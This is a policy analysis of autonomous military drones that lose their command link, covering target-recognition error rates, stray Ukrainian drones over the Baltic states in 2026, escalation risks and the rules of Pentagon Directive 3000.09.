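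Camouflage makes this worse. If nets and branches hide half of the military trucks on the second road from the software, the share of attacks that hit civilian trucks rises to 51 percent, because the civilian trucks are as visible as before. Decoys are less dangerous to bystanders, since when a drone dives on a wooden howitzer in an empty field, only the drone is lost. Armies build decoys to fool people viewing camera images, and software trained on similar images will probably mistake many of them for real weapons too.

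There is little public data on how reliably these weapons find targets in bad weather. CSIS reports that Russia's Lancet loitering munition received better sensors and retrained software, which reportedly improved its performance in poor visibility, but CSIS gives no error rates. Footage of strikes doesn't reliably show whether the weapon guided itself. The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, advertised hits on fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the final approach looked as if a person had flown it.

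Target-recognition software is known to be less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published in June 2025, found that the machine-vision drones then in use could not distinguish targets independently, and that their models needed retraining for new or complex surroundings. Kronshtadt, a Russian company, sells a system called Mushtra-E that does this retraining with images from the user's own drones.

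Public tests are few and easier than combat. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a January 2026 trial in which a Swedish drone flying over snow ranked possible targets and struck a vehicle. The drone relied on a map that people had drawn, its link was working, and a pilot stood by to take over. The trial shows that the drone's recognition and attack functions can work together, but not how it would behave on a road with civilian traffic and no pilot.

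### What examiners found in the V2U

The V2U is probably the best-documented weapon that may choose its own targets in combat. Russia's first known use of it was in February 2025, and by mid-May Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day, according to an estimate by Serhii Beskrestnov in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart and found a Chinese minicomputer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin module, which analyzes images and handles targeting, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's intel reveals inside look at Russia’s new V2U strike drone* (2025). CSIS adds that the drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available object detector.

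V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 also had a modem for mobile phone networks, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communicating with an operator, so nobody can have steered them in flight. Their recognition software makes it likely that they chose their own targets, but the missing modem doesn't prove it, just as the missing antenna didn't prove it for the Molniya that Beskrestnov described. CSIS says only that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

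The main evidence about how V2Us behave in combat is a May 2025 incident in which, CSIS reports, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as the group selecting a target autonomously. But V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems, so an operator might have redirected some of the seven. CSIS also infers that the drones recognize one another by markings on their wings, but says it can't confirm this.

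Most of the technical evidence comes from Ukraine, which has captured the wreckage but is also a party to the war. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* notes that no other source has independently confirmed Ukrainian intelligence's classification of the V2U as an AI-enabled munition. Even if every technical claim is right, calculating an error rate would require data that wreckage can't provide, including how many V2Us flew, how many found nothing, and what the rest attacked.

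Investigators know more about the Russian drone in Katola's report, which killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, summarizing reporting by The New York Times, says that operators sent the drone toward a particular gas station and that its software, reportedly trained to recognize propane tanks, chose the final target. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) calls the drone fully autonomous, while the weapons specialist McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, calls its autonomy partial because people had picked the general area.

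The recognition software may have worked as intended in this case. Someone decided to attack a gas station, and the drone then steered badly, so a more accurate detector would not have saved the three people. If the drone had reached a propane tank, it might have killed more people.

Such weapons are still rare. According to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*, Beskrestnov said in June 2026 that both sides were running early combat tests of software that chooses a target and decides to attack. McAuliffe writes that reliable numbers are unavailable.

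### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Official inquiries have examined misidentification more thoroughly in an older system, the US Patriot air-defense missile. Its computer classifies objects on radar, and in 2003 its crews decided whether to fire. Early on March 23, local time, a crew in Kuwait saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The object was a British Tornado jet descending toward its base.

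The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how a Patriot battery mistook a Tornado jet for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down. Programmers had based the computer's criteria for identifying these missiles on models from around the world, which made the criteria so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado should have answered the battery's coded "friend or foe" signal, but its transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

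The battery was poorly connected because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It reached headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery, so it lacked the wider picture of the airspace and a second set of identification codes that coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly.

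On April 2, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties during the 30-day campaign, so the two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. But the Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of these 11 targets, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. As with the trucks, even a low error rate produced a large share of wrong attacks because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles.

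Britain responded by working on a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a check of each aircraft's transponder after takeoff. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to the identification system, protected return corridors, and more operator control over the Patriot's major actions. Training exercises had already revealed the poor identification, and the board was "puzzled" that a lasting fix had never received enough support.

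Neither Patriot error rate applies to a disconnected drone. A Patriot uses radar tracks instead of camera images, and its crew believed they were under attack, so holding fire seemed dangerous. Little is lost if a munition searching a road passes up a doubtful target. The shootdowns do show that software can apply its rules correctly and still attack friendly forces because the rules are too broad. They also show that people add little protection if all they see is the software's label. A drone operator with live video can judge a target better than the Patriot crew could, so losing the link removes a more useful check than the one that failed in Kuwait.

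### Sixty wrong strikes in 10,000 sorties

Suppose an army flies 10,000 drone sorties, the link fails in 60 percent of them, and each disconnected drone has a 1 percent chance of striking the wrong target. The army should expect 10,000 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 60 wrong strikes. If the errors are independent, the actual number will usually fall between 45 and 75.

As in the earlier example of 200 munitions, a shared flaw can produce the same average number of wrong strikes in a single burst, and the army may get no warning. Suppose the army spreads these sorties over 100 days, so that 60 drones lose contact each day. If errors are independent, the chance of getting through the first week without a wrong strike is only 1.5 percent, so the army will soon learn that it has a problem. Suppose instead that the software works perfectly on 99 days but misidentifies vehicles under fresh snow, and it snows on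 one day. All 60 wrong strikes then happen on that day. The chance of a first week without a wrong strike is now 93 percent, so commanders may come to trust the drones before the flaw appears.

Such a fault is harder to catch in disconnected drones because they send back no video of what they hit. Unless another drone is watching, the army may learn about the first mistakes from the enemy or from the victims' families. By then most of that day's drones may have flown.

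### How many tests are enough

To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of a weapon's strikes hit the wrong target, an army would need about 300 error-free trials before deployment. If the true error rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of n trials in a row without an error would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at 299 trials. If one trial goes wrong, the total needed rises to about 470. A single success, like the Swedish test, is compatible at the same confidence level with an error rate as high as 95 percent.

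The trials also have to resemble combat. A drone that flies over a field containing only a target vehicle has no chance to attack an ambulance, so 300 such flights provide almost no evidence about whether it would. Similarly, 300 flights in summer would not uncover the snow fault. An army that wanted separate evidence for each combination of four kinds of terrain and five kinds of weather would need 20 × 300 = 6,000 trials. It could run fewer if it had good reason to think that the software behaves similarly in several of these conditions.

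Retraining also makes reliability harder to establish. If an army updates the recognition software every month to keep up with new camouflage, last month's trials tested a different version from the one now in use. Simulations can make it practical to repeat the tests after each update, but they won't reveal a fault in recognizing snow-covered vehicles if the simulator's designers never thought to include them.

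### How often people get it wrong

People also attack the wrong targets. In April 1994, two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people (GAO 1997). During the 2003 campaign, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. A ban on weapons that ever misidentify a target would also rule out piloted aircraft.

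These cases can't give us an error rate, though, because nobody recorded how often pilots in similar situations identified a target correctly. Dividing the number of cases by the 41,000 sorties of 2003 would be misleading, since many of those crews never had to decide whether to fire. Jajcay's tally of FPV sorties gives rates for hits and technical failures, but it doesn't count mistaken targets.

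A fair experiment would give operators and software the same recorded approaches, including civilian trucks, decoys and smoke, and count the wrong attacks by each. The operators should see the grainy video they would have in combat and work at the end of a long shift. If the operators chose wrongly 2 percent of the time and the software 1 percent, an army that accepts piloted strikes would have little reason to reject the software for its average accuracy, though it could still object that every copy might share the same flaw.

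When a drone loses its link, the operator can no longer decide for it, so the choice is between completing the strike and stopping. Showing that the software is as accurate as a human would not settle that choice. In the earlier example of the supply truck, a strike was worth completing only if it had about a 97 percent chance of being right. If operators and software were both wrong 5 percent of the time, neither should attack that truck.

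The human error rate matters more when a person marked the target before the link failed, because any mistake the operator made carries over to the attack. The drone may also lose its lock on the target, or something may change during the dive, but these added risks are small over ten seconds. If a drone searches alone for an hour, its accuracy depends on its software's error rate in that particular place, which no army has published.

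## Whether disconnected weapons widen wars

Advocates of cautious defaults worry that a weapon nobody can recall could cause inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows wider or more violent through acts that nobody intended to have that effect. For example, a drone may attack the wrong target in the wrong country.

### How one stray weapon could escalate a conflict

On a long flight, a small heading error could take a disconnected weapon across a border. A drone that flies 1,000 kilometers with an uncorrected error of three degrees ends up about 52 kilometers off course. If that puts it over another country, the government there has to decide whether the flight was an attack.

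A disconnected weapon might also strike after its own side has agreed to stop. Suppose an army launches 20 long-range drones an hour, each takes five and a half hours to reach its target, and nobody can contact them on the way. If leaders agree to an immediate ceasefire, 110 drones are still in the air, and dozens may hit the other side after the ceasefire begins. Negotiators can avoid this by starting the ceasefire six hours after the agreement, provided the army stops launching at once. The delay doesn't help a leader who wants to cancel a particular strike at the last minute because it now looks too provocative.

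Even a strike that one side regrets can look deliberate to the other. Losing contact with the weapon makes the misunderstanding harder to clear up, because operators who can't see what the weapon did can't quickly explain it. A government that ordered the attack could also claim to have lost contact, so the victim has little reason to believe that explanation.

A cautious default reduces these dangers without removing them. A munition that disarms itself and falls across a border has still entered another country's airspace, though it is much less likely to kill anyone. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that some drones apparently do the opposite, attacking wherever they are after being knocked off target. Its source is Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian adviser who also described the Molniya without an antenna. Near a border,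 a drone like that could attack a neighboring country because its navigation failed.

### The drones that entered Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland

The best evidence on stray weapons comes from Ukraine's 2026 campaign against Ust-Luga and Primorsk, two Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea. The Finnish armed forces estimated that Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones toward targets around the eastern Gulf of Finland in one week in late March, according to the Polish outlet Forsal.

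Some of the drones ended up in NATO countries. On the night of March 23, one flew over Belarus and came down in southeastern Lithuania. Two nights later, around 2:30 a.m., another exploded in the Krāslava region of Latvia, and at 3:43 a.m. a third crossed from Russia into Estonia and hit the chimney of the Auvere power station, less than 50 kilometers from Ust-Luga. Military Times reports that the Auvere strike injured nobody and didn't affect the plant's output, but Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo, the commander of Estonia's forces, was fairly confident that the drone carried explosives. The government held an emergency meeting, and a nationwide phone alert caused confusion because it didn't name the region in danger. On March 29, two drones crashed near Kouvola in Finland. Finnish authorities confirmed that at least one was Ukrainian, and Kyiv apologized, according to The Kyiv Independent's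 *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026).

The political damage was greatest in Latvia. Three drones flew in on May 7, and one crashed, one struck an empty fuel depot near Rezekne, and one flew out again, according to the BBC report reprinted in Ada Derana's *Latvian PM resigns after row over stray Ukrainian drones* (2026). Residents complained that their phones gave no warning until an hour after one of the crashes. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) adds that the strike damaged four tanks at the depot, which is 40 kilometers inside the country, and hurt nobody. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa forced out her defense minister, Andris Sprūds, that weekend. His party then left the coalition, and she resigned on May 14.

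A few stray drones helped bring down Latvia's government within a week, but the dispute was over the country's own defenses, not over whether to retaliate or abandon Ukraine. Siliņa accused Sprūds of deploying anti-drone equipment too slowly, according to The Irish Times' *Latvian government collapses over Russia-bound Ukrainian drones* (2026), and The Kyiv Independent says the incident exposed existing tensions in the coalition.

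On May 19, a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a Ukrainian drone over southern Estonia. AFP's *NATO Jet Shoots Down Stray Ukrainian Drone In Estonia* (2026) calls this NATO's first interception of a foreign drone over a Baltic state since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. That same week, Lithuania halted flights at Vilnius airport and sent members of parliament to underground shelters after a drone alarm, Lrytas' *„Politico“: klastingas V. Putino planas Baltijos šalyse subliuško* (2026) reports. French jets shot down another drone over Latvia on June 8, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine, Baltic countries deepen drone cooperation amid airspace concerns* (2026). On the night before November 11, at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace, and one of the shelter warnings covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people, according to Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations,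 Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026).

In December, Estonia's new defense minister, Martin Herem, reported that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonia that year, on 12 different days. Six had fallen there, including the one the F-16 shot down, and most of the 39 stayed only a few minutes. ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) also reports his caution that Estonian radars detect objects below 100 meters only intermittently, so the true number may be higher. Even if Ukraine had sent no drones all year except the 2,500 in that one week in March, 39 would be only 1.6 percent of them.

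### Why they went astray

Andrii Sybiha, Ukraine's foreign minister, acknowledged that the drones that hit Latvia were Ukrainian but said Russia had deliberately diverted them with electronic warfare. Höller calls this the strongest public confirmation yet of such a tactic. But Ukraine had an obvious reason to blame Russia, because it had just damaged an ally's fuel depot. Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former senior official in Latvia's defense ministry, offers a plausible motive in an account UNIAN took from The Times. He says Russia can test NATO's air defenses and cause political trouble at little cost by diverting a few drones.

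It is less clear whether Russia can steer the drones. To make a drone fly 50 kilometers too far west, a spoofer has to make its autopilot calculate a position 50 kilometers too far east, and keep this up for about 17 minutes if the drone flies at 180 kilometers an hour. A false signal meant only to protect a port could push a passing drone off course in the same way, so the flight path alone may not show whether the Russian crew wanted the drone to reach Estonia or just to miss Ust-Luga.

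Jaak Tarien, a former commander of the Estonian Air Force, doubts that Russia takes control of Ukraine's drones. In ERR News' *Former Air Force chief*, he suggests that the drones navigate mostly by terrain and their own motion sensors, but that Russia misleads some when they check their position by GPS, causing them to "wander on their own." He guesses that this happens to fewer than 10 percent of the drones Ukraine sends, and says he can't confirm any of it.

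Ukraine may also have made mistakes. Small navigation errors grow with distance. Herem lists human or technical errors in a drone's settings as possible causes, alongside Russian air defense. He says nobody can explain with evidence why one drone reached Estonia on November 11 after flying over Lithuania and Latvia.

Moscow instead says that Ukraine uses NATO airspace as cover. Ukraine and the Baltic governments deny it, and the evidence supports them. If Ukraine were using Estonia as a corridor, many more drones should have crossed it, and for longer than a few minutes. Russian interference with navigation is the most likely cause of most of the incursions, but the public evidence doesn't show whether Russia aimed any of the drones at NATO.

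### Disturbed navigation and lost command links

These drones flew preset routes to targets in Russia and strayed because their navigation failed, so they are only partial evidence about weapons that lose their command link. A drone that lost only its command link would probably have flown on to Ust-Luga. A working link might have helped some of the strays, since an operator with live video could have noticed an unexpected coastline and turned the drone around. But this requires video good enough to navigate by and someone watching each drone, which is hard to provide when an army launches hundreds in a night.

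The incidents also provide little evidence about weapons that choose their own targets, which could be more dangerous. A drone that flies to coordinates will hit something important in the wrong country only by bad luck, as happened at Auvere. A drone that searches for military vehicles would look for them wherever it was. NATO was holding its Spring Storm exercise in Estonia in the week of the May shootdown, so such a drone, if lost there, might have found many armored vehicles to attack.

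### Self-destruction, border limits and other routes

Allies asked Ukraine to change how it flew these missions, but none of the four affected countries asked it to stop its attacks. In April, Estonia's military intelligence chief said his country had recommended attack corridors that avoid Estonian airspace, according to ERR News' *Estonia 'recommends' Ukraine uses different drone attack corridors after airspace breaches*. In May, Hanno Pevkur, Estonia's defense minister at the time, said he and his Ukrainian counterpart had reviewed changing the drones' routes and building in "kill switches" that would destroy a drone, remotely or automatically, if it left its course. ERR News' *Estonia expects Ukraine to improve drone control after airspace breaches* (2026) doesn't report that Ukraine agreed to fit the switches. A Ukrainian official told The Kyiv Independent that Kyiv was in "daily contact"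 with its Baltic allies about preventive measures but wouldn't describe them.

Ukraine has publicly promised help mostly with drones that have already strayed. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy pledged in June to work with allies to neutralize them, and Latvia's new prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said Ukrainian counter-drone experts would arrive "immediately," according to ERR News' *Estonia, Ukraine stop short of signing drone deal after Zelenskyy visit*. No public statement confirms that Ukraine adopted self-destruction or a border limit, and drones kept entering Estonia until at least November 27.

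Each of these measures has a weakness. A remote kill switch needs a working link to a drone that may be 1,000 kilometers from home. An automatic switch, or a rule that disarms the drone at a border, needs a correct position, and a spoofed drone may calculate that it is on course. A timer doesn't depend on position, but it is too imprecise to protect Estonia. A flight of 1,000 kilometers at 180 kilometers an hour takes about five and a half hours, and a headwind of 20 kilometers an hour adds about 42 minutes. A timer that allows for that delay would let a drone in still air fly 125 kilometers past its target.

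Changing the route requires no new equipment, but any route to Ust-Luga ends close to Estonia. Rerouting also lets the Russians concentrate their defenses on the remaining corridors.

Under a more promising rule, a drone would check its satellite navigation against motion sensors or camera navigation, and disarm its warhead if the two differ by more than an agreed distance. Ukraine would lose some drones that could have recovered, but most of the others would have missed anyway. That loss seems modest compared with the danger of a live warhead entering an ally's territory. The rule would also work for a drone that has lost its command link, because the drone could disarm without an order from its operators.

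### How governments have responded

The affected governments treated the incidents as accidents. After the March crashes, none of the three Baltic states signaled that it would invoke Article 4 of NATO's treaty, under which members consult when one feels threatened, or Article 5, the promise of collective defense. All three publicly blamed spillover from Russia's war. In June, Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said allies could accept the stray drones in exchange for Russia's defeat, according to the Ukrainian outlet DSnews.

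Estonia has also been careful about shooting. Merilo said his forces can't engage a drone if there is "even the slightest risk" that their fire could carry into Russia, and Herem says Russia likewise avoids firing toward Estonia. On September 1, a drone flew toward the border city of Narva. Estonia activated its ground-based air defenses and Turkish jets took off, but the drone turned back toward Russia before it reached the border (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). The jets didn't fire at it or at another drone that entered Estonia half an hour later.

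Russia has been less restrained in its statements. On May 19, its foreign intelligence service claimed without evidence that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from the Baltic states, and threatened "just retribution," according to the Los Angeles Times' *A NATO fighter jet shoots down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026). The Kyiv Independent reports that the agency also claimed to know where Latvia's "decision-making centers" are. The stray drones gave Russia a pretext for these threats, but it has not acted on them so far.

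This is good evidence that not every stray weapon leads to escalation, but it comes mostly from cases in which the drones belonged to a friendly country. By contrast, on the night of September 9–10, 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. NATO fighters shot several of them down. Many were apparently unarmed decoys, and Russia denied targeting Poland. Donald Trump suggested it could have been a mistake, but Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk rejected this. Poland requested consultations under Article 4, and NATO sent more forces to its eastern flank.

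Much of the difference comes from what a government already believes about the sender. Suppose a drone is 20 times as likely to cross the border on a night when the sender intends it as on a night when the sender doesn't. If Estonia initially puts the chance of a deliberate Ukrainian incursion at 0.1 percent, seeing a drone raises it to about 2 percent. If Poland initially puts the chance of a deliberate Russian incursion at 20 percent, seeing the same drone raises it to about 83 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an apology that satisfied Estonia might not satisfy a rival of the sender.

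Even so, Poland and its allies didn't attack Russia. Lithuania didn't retaliate either in July 2025, when a Russian Gerbera drone carrying about two kilograms of explosives was found at a military training ground about 100 kilometers inside NATO territory. Governments can believe that an incursion was deliberate, or at least reckless, and still decide that a wider war would be worse.

Nobody died in any of these cases, partly through luck. In 2026, at least 13 drones came down in the four northern countries: six in Estonia, four in Latvia, two in Finland and one in Lithuania. Even if each had a one in ten chance of killing someone, there would be about a 25 percent chance that none of the 13 did. Latvia might have handled the Rezekne strike less calmly if the tanks had been full and workers had been standing beside them.

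### What war games add

War games let researchers study crises that have not happened, although players know that nobody will die. Two war games are relevant, in different ways, to whether disconnected weapons widen wars.

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, ran a wargame about a future confrontation in East Asia involving the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea. Autonomous systems were in wide use, and their speed led to inadvertent escalation during the game. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals countries send one another in a crisis, especially signals that they want to de-escalate.

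This was one exploratory game with no comparison group, so it can't show how often autonomous weapons escalate a crisis or whether people would have escalated it too. It also tested the effects of machine speed, not of lost links. A single munition that flies on to a depot doesn't set off a rapid exchange between machines. But the point about signals applies more strongly to a disconnected weapon, which can't receive a new order even if its commanders understand that the other side wants to stop.

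In the crisis scenarios in Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), groups of national security professionals responded with more restraint when an opponent shot down a drone than when it shot down an aircraft with people aboard. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, checked this result with a survey experiment and historical cases. It also fits what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down a US surveillance drone and Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have been disproportionate. After the shootdown over Estonia, Ukraine apologized instead of protesting, which would have been much harder if a Ukrainian pilot had died.

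Lin-Greenberg's result, though, is about a country that loses its own drone. It suggests that governments can shoot down lost drones without starting a crisis, but not that they would forgive a stray drone that killed their citizens, for example by hitting a barracks. Leaders may also send drones on missions they would consider too risky for a crew. If they fly ten times as many missions and each loss is a fifth as likely to escalate, the total risk doubles.

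The players in RAND's game also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to signal resolve. In a crisis, a government might likewise announce that it has set its drones to complete their missions if jammed. The opponent can't inspect a software setting the way it can watch a ship leave port, so it may dismiss the announcement as a bluff and jam the drones anyway. The first strike by a disconnected drone would then look like a decision to escalate, even if it came from a setting that someone had changed weeks earlier.

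## Who decides the setting

By the time a munition loses contact, several groups have already narrowed down what it can do next. Officials write a policy, staff officers turn it into requirements, and a company builds and programs the weapon. Testers and lawyers review it, a commander sets limits for the operation, and an operator loads the mission. An early choice can remove options for everyone who decides later. For example, if the company fits a fuze that can't return to a safe state, no commander can order the munition to disarm.

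### From policy to the launch crew

Suppose an army wants a one-way munition to attack air-defense radars. Policy officials decide which behaviors need special approval. Staff officers then write the requirement, which may be the most important step because it determines the hardware. If the requirement calls for a munition that can reach a known radar after 30 minutes without a communications link, the manufacturer has to include good navigation and a seeker. If it doesn't call for a way to disarm the munition in flight, the manufacturer will probably leave that out to save money and weight, and adding it later would require a new fuze and new tests.

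The company decides which options appear in the settings menu and which one is active on delivery. Testers can report that an option doesn't work, but they can't choose the setting. Lawyers can approve the weapon for only some uses, for example against radars in open country but not in towns. The commander can forbid options on the menu, and the operator chooses from those that remain.

| Who | What they can fix | What they can change later |
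|---|---|---|
| Policy officials | Which behaviors need special approval | They can grant a waiver or rewrite the policy |
| Requirements staff | Whether the weapon must be able to return, disarm or strike without a link | Very little after the company has finished the design |
| Manufacturer | The menu and the factory setting | Both, through a software update, if the buyer agrees |
| Testers | Which options have evidence behind them | They can call for new tests after a change |
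| Lawyers | Which uses they consider lawful | They can review the weapon again after a modification |
| Commander | Targets, area, time limits and permitted options | All of these, between launches |
| Operator | The option for this flight | Nothing once the link fails |

In practice, the operator may never choose a setting. In the earlier example, the link failed on 6,000 of 10,000 sorties. If four crews in five never open the settings menu, the factory setting determines what happens on about 4,800 of those sorties.

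### A factory setting

DeltaQuad's manual for the Evo Tactical doesn't describe the aircraft as armed, but it shows how much a manufacturer can decide in advance. An aircraft flying a mission plan continues the plan despite the return setting, but this exception appears only in a warning further down the page. An owner who reads only the first part might wrongly expect the aircraft to return.

In the ordinary menu, the owner can only choose whether the aircraft returns or ignores the lost link. Holding position, landing and shutting down appear only in the software's Advanced Mode. DeltaQuad calls continuing the mission "inherent" to the aircraft, so it is unclear whether an owner can override it by selecting another action.

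Settings can also combine in ways an owner doesn't expect. If the owner has disabled the lost-link response and the link fails while the aircraft is paused in flight, it circles until contact returns or the battery runs low. If the battery runs low first, a separate low-battery setting takes over. On an armed aircraft, someone would have to check what the low-battery setting does with the warhead.

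Continuing the mission is a sensible default for an aircraft that takes photographs, because a crew that expects to lose contact still wants the pictures. If an arms maker copied the same settings to an armed aircraft, it would carry out any planned strike even after losing contact, although nobody had chosen that default for armed use.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon has regulated autonomy in weapons since November 2012 through Directive 3000.09. The first version required designers to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select and engage any target that an authorized operator had not already selected. The rule barred the weapon from continuing its mission and choosing new targets, but it allowed every other default, from self-neutralization to a strike on a preselected target. It was less clear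 whether the rule covered a one-way drone, which is arguably a munition rather than a platform that carries one.

A weapon had to meet the rule to get ordinary approval, but one that didn't could still enter service if three senior officials approved it before formal development and again before fielding.

The Department of Defense left this rule out when it reissued the directive in January 2023, but the new text has a similar effect. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to act as an autonomous weapon. A drone that normally waits for an operator to choose targets but selects and attacks them on its own after losing the link has such a mode, so it needs senior approval. Software can't count as the operator, because the 2023 text defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch notes.

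The two versions differ more over accidents. Suppose a drone's tracking software tends to switch to a neighboring truck when smoke hides the one the operator marked. The 2012 rule required designers to prevent this in a disconnected drone, regardless of what they had intended. The 2023 exemption depends on how the weapon is intended to operate, so this fault is covered by more general duties to test the weapon and minimize failures. Neither version specifies whether a disconnected weapon should return, wait, disarm or finish an attack on a marked target.

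Most weapons that choose their own targets need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Among other things, these officials check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that testers have assessed it against realistic enemy countermeasures.

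Some defensive weapons are exempt if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects, not people. Since 2023 the exemption has covered weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It depends on a person being able to intervene, and the directive doesn't specify whether it still applies when an uncrewed vessel loses its communications link but keeps defending itself.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the four reviewing officials asks. The 2012 version of the directive did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause lacks that exception, but another paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. The waiver also doesn't cover the directive's separate testing rules.

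The law reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defense secretary to notify Congress's defense committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the reason for the waiver and give its expected duration. The requirement gives Congress no veto, and a weapon could be in combat for weeks before the notice arrives. The public learns less than Congress does. In September 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

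Even people inside the military misread the directive. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy in 2023, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense. But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes an Army colonel who developed counter-drone technology and believed the policy forbade uses of autonomy that it allows without senior review. Misreading the directive could make a weapon's default either more or less cautious than the policy requires.

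### The update Trump ordered

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order appears in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly a plan to adopt military AI faster. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Nobody can do this with a disconnected munition. The Pentagon could conclude that such a munition should stop, or that the requirement applies to the system as a whole and not to every minute of a flight.

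The memorandum also instructs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon writes this into its contracts, a manufacturer would have no right to change the lost-link default in a routine software update without that approval.

The 90 days ended around September 3. No updated directive had become public by early December, although one may exist. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so their members should know whether it has changed.

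In April 2026, without announcing it, the Pentagon approved a new version of its related doctrine on choosing targets. The document is unclassified but unpublished. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems." The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

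A force built on this model would have to decide what its weapons do when a lost link ends the monitoring. But the chapter describes a possible future, and nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that the chapter authorizes a particular weapon or setting. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets." That is current practice, which the directive would allow the Pentagon to change after a senior review.

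The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put more of these rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft defense bill the committee finished on June 10. The draft would make the existing review process a legal requirement and create a repository of failures and near misses. Weapons would need a method of termination, fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and records of how they selected their targets. The Pentagon would still have to decide what the fail-safe mechanisms should do when a lost link rules out manual control. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

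### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would speed up the adoption of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to propose a commander by January 7, 2027, and reach initial capability by October 1. The president can create the command on his own authority, but the special budget and buying powers Hegseth described may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

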